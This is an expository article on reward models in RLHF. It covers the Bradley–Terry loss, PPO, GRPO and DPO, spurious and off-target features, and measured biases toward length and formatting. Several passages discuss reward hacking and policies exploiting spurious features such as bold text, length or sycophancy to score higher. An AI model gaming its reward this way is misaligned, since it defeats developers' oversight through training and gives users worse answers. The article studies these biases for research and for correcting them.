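# Robustness of reward models to spurious features that training did not target

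## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives a single score that stands in for human judgement. Language model developers use them where no program can check whether an answer is good, as with advice or a summary. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit the reward model to those comparisons, then train a language model to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

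A reward model's scores stand in for the true reward, the quality that developers want but usually cannot observe directly. A model fitted to human choices also picks up surface features of the answers people chose, such as length or a confident tone, and much research tries to remove the influence of these features on the scores one at a time. Whether removing one feature's influence affects the others depends on how the scores arise and how training turns them into behaviour.

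Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example instructions and answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. Next, they collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The model being optimised is called the policy, and the starting model, which they keep frozen for comparison, is called the reference policy. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose methods it reused for ChatGPT, with roughly 10,000 instruction examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

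### From a comparison to a score

An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two answers, and marks one as better. Call the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The annotator supplies no number, so the developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. Each item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

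$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A neural network's output can be negative and a strength cannot, so one writes $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ may take any value. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores enters. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1+0.368)$, or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives $1/(1+0.135)$, or 88%. The formula also runs backwards: if 73 annotators in 100 choose the first answer, the gap that fits best is $\ln(73/27)$, about 1.

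Fitting the reward model $r_\theta$ then means choosing its parameters $\theta$ so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm of the probability turns this into a quantity to minimise, the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over all the comparisons. A pair in the right order with a gap of 1 costs 0.31, and with a gap of 2 it costs 0.13. A pair in the wrong order by 1 costs 1.31. The slope of the loss is steeper for mistakes too (0.73 for the misordered pair, against 0.27 and 0.12 for the other two), so most of the correction goes to pairs that the model gets wrong. The slope never quite reaches zero, however, and further training keeps widening gaps that already have the right sign. Developers usually make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting, according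 to Lambert.

The reward model is a language model with a small added layer that converts the internal state at the last token of an answer into one number. The same network scores both of the answers the annotator compared. The loss has no term for the annotator's reasons, so the model can lower the loss by using any property of the text that helps predict the annotator's choice.

Annotators often rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the data as if they were independent. The team therefore kept all pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses.

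### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose someone adds a number $b(x)$ to every score on prompt $x$, choosing a different number for each prompt. Both answers in any comparison belong to the same prompt, so

$$\big(r(x,y_c)+b(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_r)+b(x)\big) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r),$$

and the loss does not change. A reward model that gives two answers 3 and 2 fits the data exactly as well as one that gives them 103 and 102. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, treat this as a limit on what preference data can identify: under the Bradley–Terry likelihood, comparisons determine the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone, however many comparisons there are.

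A reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another don't show which answer is better. A single score is also not the probability that an answer is right, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading it that way. Correlating scores with a feature such as length across different prompts partly measures the arbitrary constants. Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids this problem.

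The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the size of the gap between two responses' scores, since a gap of 1 means a predicted agreement rate of 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. But reward models are most commonly tested on ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that they put in the same order as the annotators did, and doubling every gap does not change it.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

Training a policy for score alone would push it towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, the objective is

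$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero only when the two policies agree. A larger coefficient $\beta$ penalizes the policy more for departing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

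This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For any policy $\pi$, write $\ell_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio that the KL divergence averages, the logarithm of the answer's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under the reference policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging then gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big]$. Put that expression into the objective, and for each prompt it becomes

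$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second cannot fall below zero, and reaches zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum: the reference policy, with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its score over $\beta$. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to one prompt,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi^*(b|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b|x)}\; e^{(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}.$$

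The per-prompt constant cancels here as well, which makes it harmless for the optimal policy. The scale of the scores does not cancel. Scores and penalty enter only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every score at a fixed $\beta$ has exactly the effect of halving $\beta$. Take three answers that the reference policy gives equally often, with scores 0, 1 and 2:

| Setting | Lowest-scoring answer | Middle answer | Highest-scoring answer |
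|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, β = 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| Scores doubled, β = 1 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| Original scores, β = 0.5 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |

The ranking is the same in every row. In practice the penalty can be far smaller than in this example. Lamparth and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 in their training runs, and at that value a score gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^5$, about 148, at the optimum. A finite training run may stop well short of the optimum, but an edit that widens a reward model's score gaps will still push the policy further from the reference, even if the edit leaves the ranking unchanged. The result can be mistaken for an effect of whatever the edit was meant to remove.

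Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley–Terry model is not a necessary choice, because a reward model only has to preserve the correct ranking, through some monotonic transformation of the true reward. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several answers, but not for the penalised objective. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models which order every pair the same way can still lead to different policies under that objective.

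### Best-of-N selection, PPO and GRPO

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which requires no further training. Developers sample $N$ answers to a prompt from a fixed policy and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so the per-prompt constant and the scale don't affect which answer is kept. If the developers then fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, the method becomes rejection sampling.

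In best-of-$N$ sampling, $N$ controls the optimisation pressure. With $N = 16$, the chance that the selected answer lies in the top tenth of the policy's answers by score is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, about 81%. The KL divergence from the original policy also measures this pressure. If no two answers tie, an answer at quantile $u$ of the score distribution becomes $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as before, and the KL divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.64 for $N=4$ and 1.84 for $N=16$. No answer becomes more than $N$ times as likely, so best-of-$N$ is a fairly mild optimiser. It is also an easy way to see which answers a reward model scores highly.

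Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, changes the policy itself. Each round goes as follows. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each complete answer. The training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token. A further network, the value function, predicts at every token the return still to come, and the difference between the actual return and this prediction is the advantage $A_t$: how much better things went than expected. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. To keep any one update small, PPO maximises

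$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once it has become 20% more likely, until the next batch. Clipping limits the step from one batch to the next, whereas the KL penalty limits the distance from the reference policy over the whole run.

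Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, keeps the clipping and drops the value function. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the answer receives this one value. The standard version adds the KL penalty directly to the loss and does not change the scores.

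If four answers to a prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Subtracting the mean removes any constant shared by all of the prompt's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so doubling all four scores does not change the update. Rescaling the scores is therefore not equivalent to changing the penalty under this method, although the two are exactly equivalent in the objective. The relative size of the gaps between scores still matters. Lowering the top score from 6 to 4 keeps the ranking the same but raises the third answer's advantage from 0 to 0.45.

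Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores gives more weight to prompts whose answers score similarly, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for that reason. With a learned reward model, when the answers in a group are nearly equal in quality, any minor property that separates their scores affects the update as much as a large difference in quality would.

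Lamparth and colleagues use GRPO for their main experiment, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model for 600 steps. Lambert reports that many projects that train on reasoning problems now remove the KL penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero. The closed-form optimum then no longer applies, and only the length of the run and the size of its steps limit how far the policy moves from its starting point.

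### The reward hidden in DPO

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, goes from comparisons to a policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) by running the closed-form solution in reverse. The rearranged equation above expresses the reward through the optimal policy, plus a term $\beta \log Z(x)$. That term depends only on the prompt, so it is a per-prompt constant, and it cancels when one substitutes the expression into the Bradley–Terry probability. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy under training and the reference policy. With $\ell_\theta$ for the log-ratio of the policy under training to the reference policy, the loss for one pair is

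$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(x,y_c) - \ell_\theta(x,y_r)]\big).$$

The quantity $\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward. One can compute it for any answer and test it in the same way as an ordinary reward model's score. DPO fits the same kind of function to the same kind of data as reward model training, so it does not avoid reward models' sensitivity to spurious features.

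PPO and GRPO score fresh answers from the current policy, while standard DPO trains on a fixed collection of answers that other models, or earlier versions of the policy, may have written. DPO's loss also constrains only the gap between the two answers in a pair. Training often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one more steeply, and the lost probability goes to text that isn't in the data. Lambert suggests this as one possible reason why DPO tends to perform slightly worse than methods that sample during training. DPO remains popular because it is much simpler to run.

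### Variants of the loss

Annotators sometimes record how much better the chosen answer is. The Llama 2 team at Meta used these ratings to set a margin $m$, which it subtracted inside the loss, $-\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r) - m)$. If the two answers were rated 5 and 2, for example, $m$ could be 3, and the reward model would need to score the chosen answer 3 higher to reach the same loss that equal scores give without a margin. The margin thus widens the reward gaps on clear-cut pairs and changes the scale of the rewards used to train a policy later. Lambert reports that the team dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

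Ties require a different change to the loss, because Bradley–Terry has no outcome for "equally good". Roitman (2026) lists this among the model's limits in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. In a classical extension by Rao and Kupper, the first answer wins with probability $\sigma(d-\alpha)$ and the second with probability $\sigma(-d-\alpha)$, where $d$ is the score gap and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The remaining probability is the chance of a tie, which is about 24% when $\alpha = 0.5$ and the scores are equal. A decided pair contributes the same term to the loss as it would under a fixed margin. The extension also uses tied pairs, which pull the two scores together, whereas a developer using the plain loss would have to discard them or label them at random. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies the idea to DPO.

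Roitman describes reward centring, which handles the free constant by subtracting a running mean from the scores. This keeps the scores near zero and makes training more numerically stable. Because it shifts every score by the same amount, it does not change the differences between scores, the rankings or the optimal policy. It also does not make scores comparable between prompts, because one overall mean cannot cancel a separate constant for each prompt.

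Using a single score per answer has more basic limits. It forces preferences to be transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C, but annotators' preferences don't always follow this rule. It also combines accuracy, tone and everything else into one number. To address this, some developers give the reward model several outputs, one per quality, though they must still combine these before using them to train a policy.

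### Bradley–Terry reward models in 2026

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) reports that the pairwise Bradley–Terry form still "dominates current practice" among reward models. But reward models now supply only part of the training signal. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes RLHF as one component of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematics answer or runs tests on code. DeepSeek's R1 recipe, for example, trains at length on problems with checkable answers and adds preference reward models in a last stage for general use.

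For answers that no program can check, one of the two main alternatives is a generative judge, a language model that reads the answers along with written instructions and gives a verdict in words. Judges cost less than human comparisons, and many teams use them to produce preference data. Lambert finds that judges still tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on tests of reward-model accuracy.

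Another way to score an answer is with a rubric. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes a list of criteria for the prompt, a judge marks each as met or not met, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria carry weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last, it scores 0.7. *CDRRM* (2026) argues for rubrics on the grounds that the older method, training a black-box score, "inherently predisposes the model to reward hacking", which means earning high scores without the quality they stand for. Rubrics are easier to inspect, but they can still be biased. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the judge to reproduce the choices in a set of preference pairs, so a bias in those choices can still affect the criteria or the verdicts. Lamparth and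 colleagues accordingly frame their analysis to cover any reward expressed as a single number, and explicitly include generative, rubric-based and verifiable rewards.

The approaches can also be combined. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains software agents on tasks where tests give only a pass or fail result. It groups the attempts by that result, has them compared in pairs within each group, and fits the 1952 Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons. The resulting scores rank attempts that had the same test result.

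## What makes a feature spurious, and what makes it off-target

Some of the properties that a reward model learns to favour make an answer better, and removing their influence makes the reward model worse. So developers need a rule for which properties the score should ignore before they correct anything.

### A definition relative to a list

Lamparth and colleagues offer such a rule. They call a measurable attribute of an answer a feature, written as a function $\phi_i(x,y)$ that turns a prompt and an answer into a number. A word count is one example, and a rating of how strongly the answer agrees with the user is another. The evaluator fixes a list of features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ and a set of prompts and answers on which to measure them. With $R$ for the true reward, feature $i$ is spurious on that set if

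$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \phi_1,\dots,\phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j\neq i}\big].$$

In words, once we know the prompt and the other listed features, learning the value of $\phi_i$ does not change the expected true reward. A feature that fails this condition is structurally relevant.

The phrase "other listed features" matters a good deal. Suppose a prompt has four equally common answers, and the true reward is simply the number of correct and relevant points:

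| Answer | Points (true reward) | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 200 |
| C | 4 | 200 |
| D | 4 | 300 |

If length is the only feature on the list, the expected true reward is 2 at 100 words, 3 at 200 and 4 at 300, so length is structurally relevant. If the evaluator adds the number of points to the list, length becomes spurious for the same set of answers, because a two-point answer has a true reward of 2 at either length.

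The rule also needs answers in which one feature varies while the others stay fixed, a condition that Lamparth and colleagues call feature realisability. Otherwise, if the list of features contained word count twice, both copies would count as spurious only because neither adds anything to the other. Natural features can also be hard to vary separately. For example, the number of exclamation marks depends partly on length, because a three-word answer has little room for them. Ratings and yes/no labels avoid this problem.

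### The causal reading

Most people who call a feature spurious are making a causal claim that changing it would not make the answer any better. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature causally spurious if it has no direct effect on true reward, so it can influence reward only through other features on the list. The statistical and causal definitions coincide only under strong conditions, the most demanding of which is that nothing outside the list affects both the features and the true reward.

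Pools of answers from several language models easily violate that condition. Suppose the more capable models also use more bold text. Bold then predicts quality in the pool, even among answers of equal length, so it is structurally relevant under the statistical definition. But adding bold to a weak model's answer would not correct its mistakes, so bold is spurious under the causal definition.

The difference matters because training a policy changes the features of its responses. A policy that learns to add bold text scores higher without gaining the capability that used to accompany it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) calls the general case reward misidentification, in which a learned reward has low error on test comparisons but produces poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. It also notes that a variable may be causal in one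 context and not in another.

### Why comparisons cannot settle the question

One might hope that enough preference data would reveal which features are spurious. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that it cannot, at least for language models acting as judges. In their model, each answer $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$ and a fixed feature value $z_i$, such as whether it contains elaboration. Leaving out a term for the order of presentation, the judge prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

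$$\sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(z_a - z_b)\big),$$

where $c$ is the judge's bias towards the feature. Now add $\delta z_i$ to every quality and subtract $\delta$ from the bias. The expression inside the brackets becomes

$$(\theta_a + \delta z_a) - (\theta_b + \delta z_b) + (c-\delta)(z_a - z_b),$$

and every $\delta$ cancels. If an elaborate answer beats a terse one by a gap of 1, the elaborate answer may be better by 1 with no bias at work, or the two may be equally good with a bias of 1. No number of comparisons distinguishes these cases. Across 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, the fit was equally good for every value of $c$, and 26 times as many comparisons did not help.

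The same algebra applies to human annotators, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the sum of quality and bias. How one divides that sum determines what a correction removes, so this ambiguity is more harmful than the free constant for each prompt, which cancels out of the optimal policy.

Separating the feature's effect from that of quality requires information from outside the comparisons. One option is to assume that quality is uncorrelated with the feature. Xu and colleagues find that this assumption improves rankings when the true correlation is low and damages them once the correlation passes a threshold, which lay between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the setting. The other option is to collect data in which the feature varies while quality stays fixed. For example, showing a judge the same content at two levels of elaboration makes it possible to estimate the bias. Kobalczyk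 and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, likewise argue for targeted interventions to overcome the limits of observational preference data.

Even the paired design assumes that the two versions are equally good. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes that assumption part of training. Its method alters the spurious features of a preferred answer, approximately preserves the rest, and treats the two versions as tied. Labelling them as tied assumes, without testing, that the altered features do not affect the answer's quality.

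There may also be no single true reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate identical answers about mental health. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and interviews showed that they differed because they used incompatible clinical frameworks. A feature such as bluntness might be irrelevant to one of these experts and important to another.

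### Length, agreement, hedging and formatting

Length is the standard example of a bias, but by the definition above it usually isn't spurious. A longer answer may cover more of the question, or it may repeat itself. Length is therefore partly informative, because only some of its variation correlates with true reward. Even the preference for long answers is not really about length. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, it chose the more elaborate one every time, but it penalised obvious filler.

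Lamparth and colleagues accept that their rule will generally class length as structurally relevant. Developers who choose to call it spurious therefore either believe that other features on the list already capture what length indicates about quality, or are willing to lose that information. Most published corrections act on a whole feature, so they cannot discount padding without also discounting useful words.

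Agreement with the user is even harder to classify. When the user offers a guess on a yes/no question, whether the answer agrees with that guess fully determines whether it is right on that prompt. Agreement is therefore structurally relevant, but it helps on some prompts and hurts on others. If users are right 80% of the time, agreeing answers are correct 80% of the time and disagreeing ones 20%, so agreement looks beneficial on average. If users are right half the time, the average difference disappears. Adding correctness to the list doesn't help, because the prompt and the answer's correctness together determine whether the answer agrees, so realisability fails.

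A narrower feature, such as praise for the user's idea, works better because it can vary among answers that are equally correct. When Lamparth and colleagues test trained policies, they count how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects, which excludes cases where the model was right to change its answer.

A hedge, such as "I'm not certain, but", helps the reader judge how far to trust an answer. If true reward includes that help, a hedge improves a doubtful answer and worsens a certain one. In their training experiment, Lamparth and colleagues take true reward to be factual accuracy alone and treat expressed confidence as spurious. That treatment is right on the causal reading, because writing "95% sure" does not correct a wrong date.

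The statistical reading is less clear. Before that training, their model stated higher confidence for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one about 71% of the time, so its confidence carried some information about accuracy across questions. But the definition compares answers to the same question, and the 71% figure does not measure that comparison separately.

Whether formatting is a spurious feature depends on the request. If a user asks for a bulleted list, bullets are part of a good answer, and they are structurally relevant in a test set with enough such prompts. More often, users don't ask for a format but still seem to favour one.

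The largest recent body of evidence on this comes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes in French. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a strength for each of 116 language models and terms for the differences in presentation between the two answers.

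Their estimate for bold text depended on which other features the model included. When bold was the only presentation feature, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27.0% higher odds of winning. That figure fell to 19.0% with headers, lists, emoji and code blocks added, and to 11.0% with length and several measures of language added as well, on a slightly smaller sample. In that last model, length was associated with 8.3% higher odds and more varied vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds. Bold, lists and length tend to occur together, so no version of the model isolates the contribution of any one of them.

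The associations also varied by task. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds in coding requests and 6.1% lower odds in writing requests, though the task labels came from unvalidated keyword rules.

These results don't establish that bold is a bias. Models that formatted more heavily also had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but this could be because formatting sways voters, because better models organise their answers better, or both. Zilinskas and colleagues reasoned that if formatting were only a distraction, adjusting the ranking for it should make it agree more closely with capability benchmarks. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with all seven benchmarks they could use, but every difference was compatible with zero. They conclude that only an experiment that randomly varies presentation while holding content fixed could separate the explanations.

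### How a spurious feature enters the score

The Bradley–Terry loss has no access to true reward, and it is easy to see what it responds to instead. Take a partly trained reward model and add $c\,\phi$ to all its scores. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers changes by $c\,\Delta\phi$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the amount by which the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one on the feature. Starting from $c=0$, the slope of the average loss is

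$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to the annotator's choice. A small positive $c$ lowers the loss whenever the chosen answers have more of the feature, on an average that gives most weight to the pairs the model gets wrong. Whether the feature has anything to do with quality does not enter the formula.

A weak regularity in the training data is enough for a reward model to learn a spurious feature. Lamparth and colleagues report an estimate that always preferring the longer answer reproduces 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a large public voting site. A reward model that scores both answers equally has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 per pair. Scoring the longer answer higher by $\ln(0.571/0.429)$, about 0.29, reduces the loss to 0.683. That reduction is small, but the rule applies to over 96% of pairs, and a network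 can learn it early and easily.

A feature may predict choices because annotators respond to it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that they may unconsciously associate longer answers with better or more comprehensive ones. A feature may also predict choices because it accompanies some quality that the reward model detects poorly. A more capable reward model could rely less on such a feature, since the feature no longer helps to predict choices once the model detects the quality itself. When the annotators have the bias, neither a more capable model nor more comparisons from the same annotators will help.

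The same feature can also be favored in one dataset and disfavored in another. In another estimate that Lamparth and colleagues cite, always choosing the neutral answer over the informative one matched 58.0% of the relevant choices in the PRISM dataset but 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. A reward model with no other information would learn a positive weight for neutrality from PRISM and a negative one from Chatbot Arena.

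### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined which features reward models learn from two datasets of human choices. The first, PRISM, yields 57,900 pairs of answers. About 1,400 users rated answers from 1 to 100, and the answers in each conversation's opening turn came from a pool of 21 language models. The second, Community Alignment, has 137,000 pairs in the English-language subset they used. Its roughly 770 users picked the best of four answers, all written by the same Llama model.

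For each dataset, they trained the same 1-billion-parameter model 25 times with a Bradley–Terry loss, on different subsets of users. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from 5. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that models trained on the pair gave to the human's choice, minus the average for models not trained on it. Averages of 0.95 and 0.40, for example, would give a score of 0.55. Because the subsets were split by user, models not trained on a pair were not trained on that person's other choices either.

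To explain the scores, the team labelled each answer with 84 features, added the datasets' information about users and models, and trained a small network to predict the scores from these inputs. They divided each prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, a standard way of assigning credit. The table gives the average size of the contribution from selected feature groups.

| Feature group | PRISM, pairs in training | PRISM, unseen pairs | Community, pairs in training | Community, unseen pairs |
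|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Strength of the human preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Information about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Length and complexity affected the reward models' preferences at least twice as much on unseen pairs as on training pairs. The models tended to score the longer or more complex answer higher by default, and they memorised the training pairs in which the human had chosen the shorter or simpler one. This is worrying for training a policy, because nearly every answer a policy writes is new to the reward model.

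Two of the other strong predictors come from how researchers built the datasets. In PRISM, the reward models scored some language models' answers consistently higher than others', presumably by recognising their style, and their ranking of the language models closely matched the users' ranking. Authorship does help predict quality in PRISM, so the statistical definition may well class it as structurally relevant. Every answer in Community Alignment has the same author, so authorship has no predictive value there. The effect of user information in that dataset came mainly from people with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or choice of topic that would explain this effect.

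The strength of the human preference contributed much more on training pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as the models wasting capacity by widening the gaps on easy pairs, which keeps lowering the loss, when they could have been memorising difficult ones. In PRISM, the result follows partly from the training loss, which included a margin based on users' ratings. The models trained on Community Alignment showed the same pattern without such ratings.

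The low figures for sycophancy are weak evidence that it has no effect on reward models' scores, because the figures are averages over all pairs and the two answers in a pair seldom differed on these labels. The models did markedly worse on unseen pairs where only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question, so if anything they scored such answers lower than the users did.

These results come from small models that the team deliberately trained for three passes over the data, although accuracy peaked after one. Accuracy then fell from 65% to 63% for PRISM and from 72% to 69% for Community Alignment. A smaller-scale repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated scores. The figures for unseen pairs are noisy because each pair was absent from only five runs. The contributions are associations, so they do not show that changing a feature would change the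 score.

### Targeted, off-target and held-out features

Developers decide which features to treat as spurious, then design a correction to make the reward model ignore some of them. These features are targeted, and the other spurious features are off-target for that correction.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve relating length to reward and targets length alone. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five features: length in characters, line breaks, word overlap, exclamation marks and the markers for bold text. The same feature can therefore have different labels under the two methods:

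| Feature | Correction for length alone | Correction for the five format features |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Targeted | Targeted |
| Bold text | Off-target | Targeted |
| Expressed confidence | Off-target | Off-target |
| Factual accuracy | Not spurious | Not spurious |

The table assumes that the evaluator has declared length, bold and confidence spurious for the prompts in question. If the prompts asked for key terms in bold, bold would belong in the last row.

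Developers who watch an off-target feature while tuning a correction tend to choose settings that look good on it, so a good result on that feature means less. A held-out feature is an off-target feature that nobody measures until the correction is final. For instance, a team might tune against length while monitoring bold and confidence, and test for excessive praise only at the end. Held-out features are different from the held-out answers on which Verhoeven and colleagues tested their models. A feature stops being held out once the team uses results on it to revise the correction.

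All of these labels depend on the panel, the stated list of spurious features on which the evaluator tests the reward model or a policy trained with it. Lamparth and colleagues treat developers' decision to remove a feature as a declaration that it is spurious, and they do not require proof from preference data. If an evaluator leaves length off the panel because it is partly informative, a correction for confident tone could make a policy's answers much longer and the test would not register any off-target change. A clean result covers only the features on the panel, and a policy may still exploit one that nobody listed.

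## Measuring a reward model's reliance on surface features

After choosing a panel of features, an evaluator has to measure the reward model's reliance on each one. Reliance is how much the model's score depends on a feature over a stated set of answers. Evaluators can estimate it from existing answers, by checking whether the score rises and falls with the feature, or they can edit answers and score them again. The two methods sometimes give different results for the same reward model, even for the direction of a bias.

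### Regressing scores on features

The cheapest method needs only a set of answers, their scores and a measure of each feature. The evaluator fits

$$r(x,y) = a_x + b_1\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + b_K\phi_K(x,y) + \text{error},$$

where $b_i$ is the number of points of score that go with one more unit of feature $i$. The separate intercept $a_x$ absorbs the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

The coefficients mix reliance with real differences in quality. Suppose the score equals the true reward $R$ plus $c$ times the length $\phi$. A regression on length alone then gives, for one prompt, the slope

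$$c + \frac{\text{Cov}(R,\phi)}{\text{Var}(\phi)}.$$

In the earlier example of four answers with two or four correct points each, a reward model that counted the points and ignored length ($c=0$) would still show a slope of one point per 100 words and a correlation of 0.71 with length. Evaluators could correct for this by adding a measure of quality to the regression, but they rarely have one.

Leaving out the intercepts causes a different error. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and a 2023 model built on the small language model DeBERTa. Across all the answers in the test set RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between score and length ranged from 0.27 to 0.61. The paper also sampled 64 answers to each of 512 other prompts and computed the correlation within each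 prompt, which averaged 0.10 in magnitude across the five models. The two measurements used different answers, so pooling may not explain the whole gap. But best-of-N selection and GRPO only compare answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for them.

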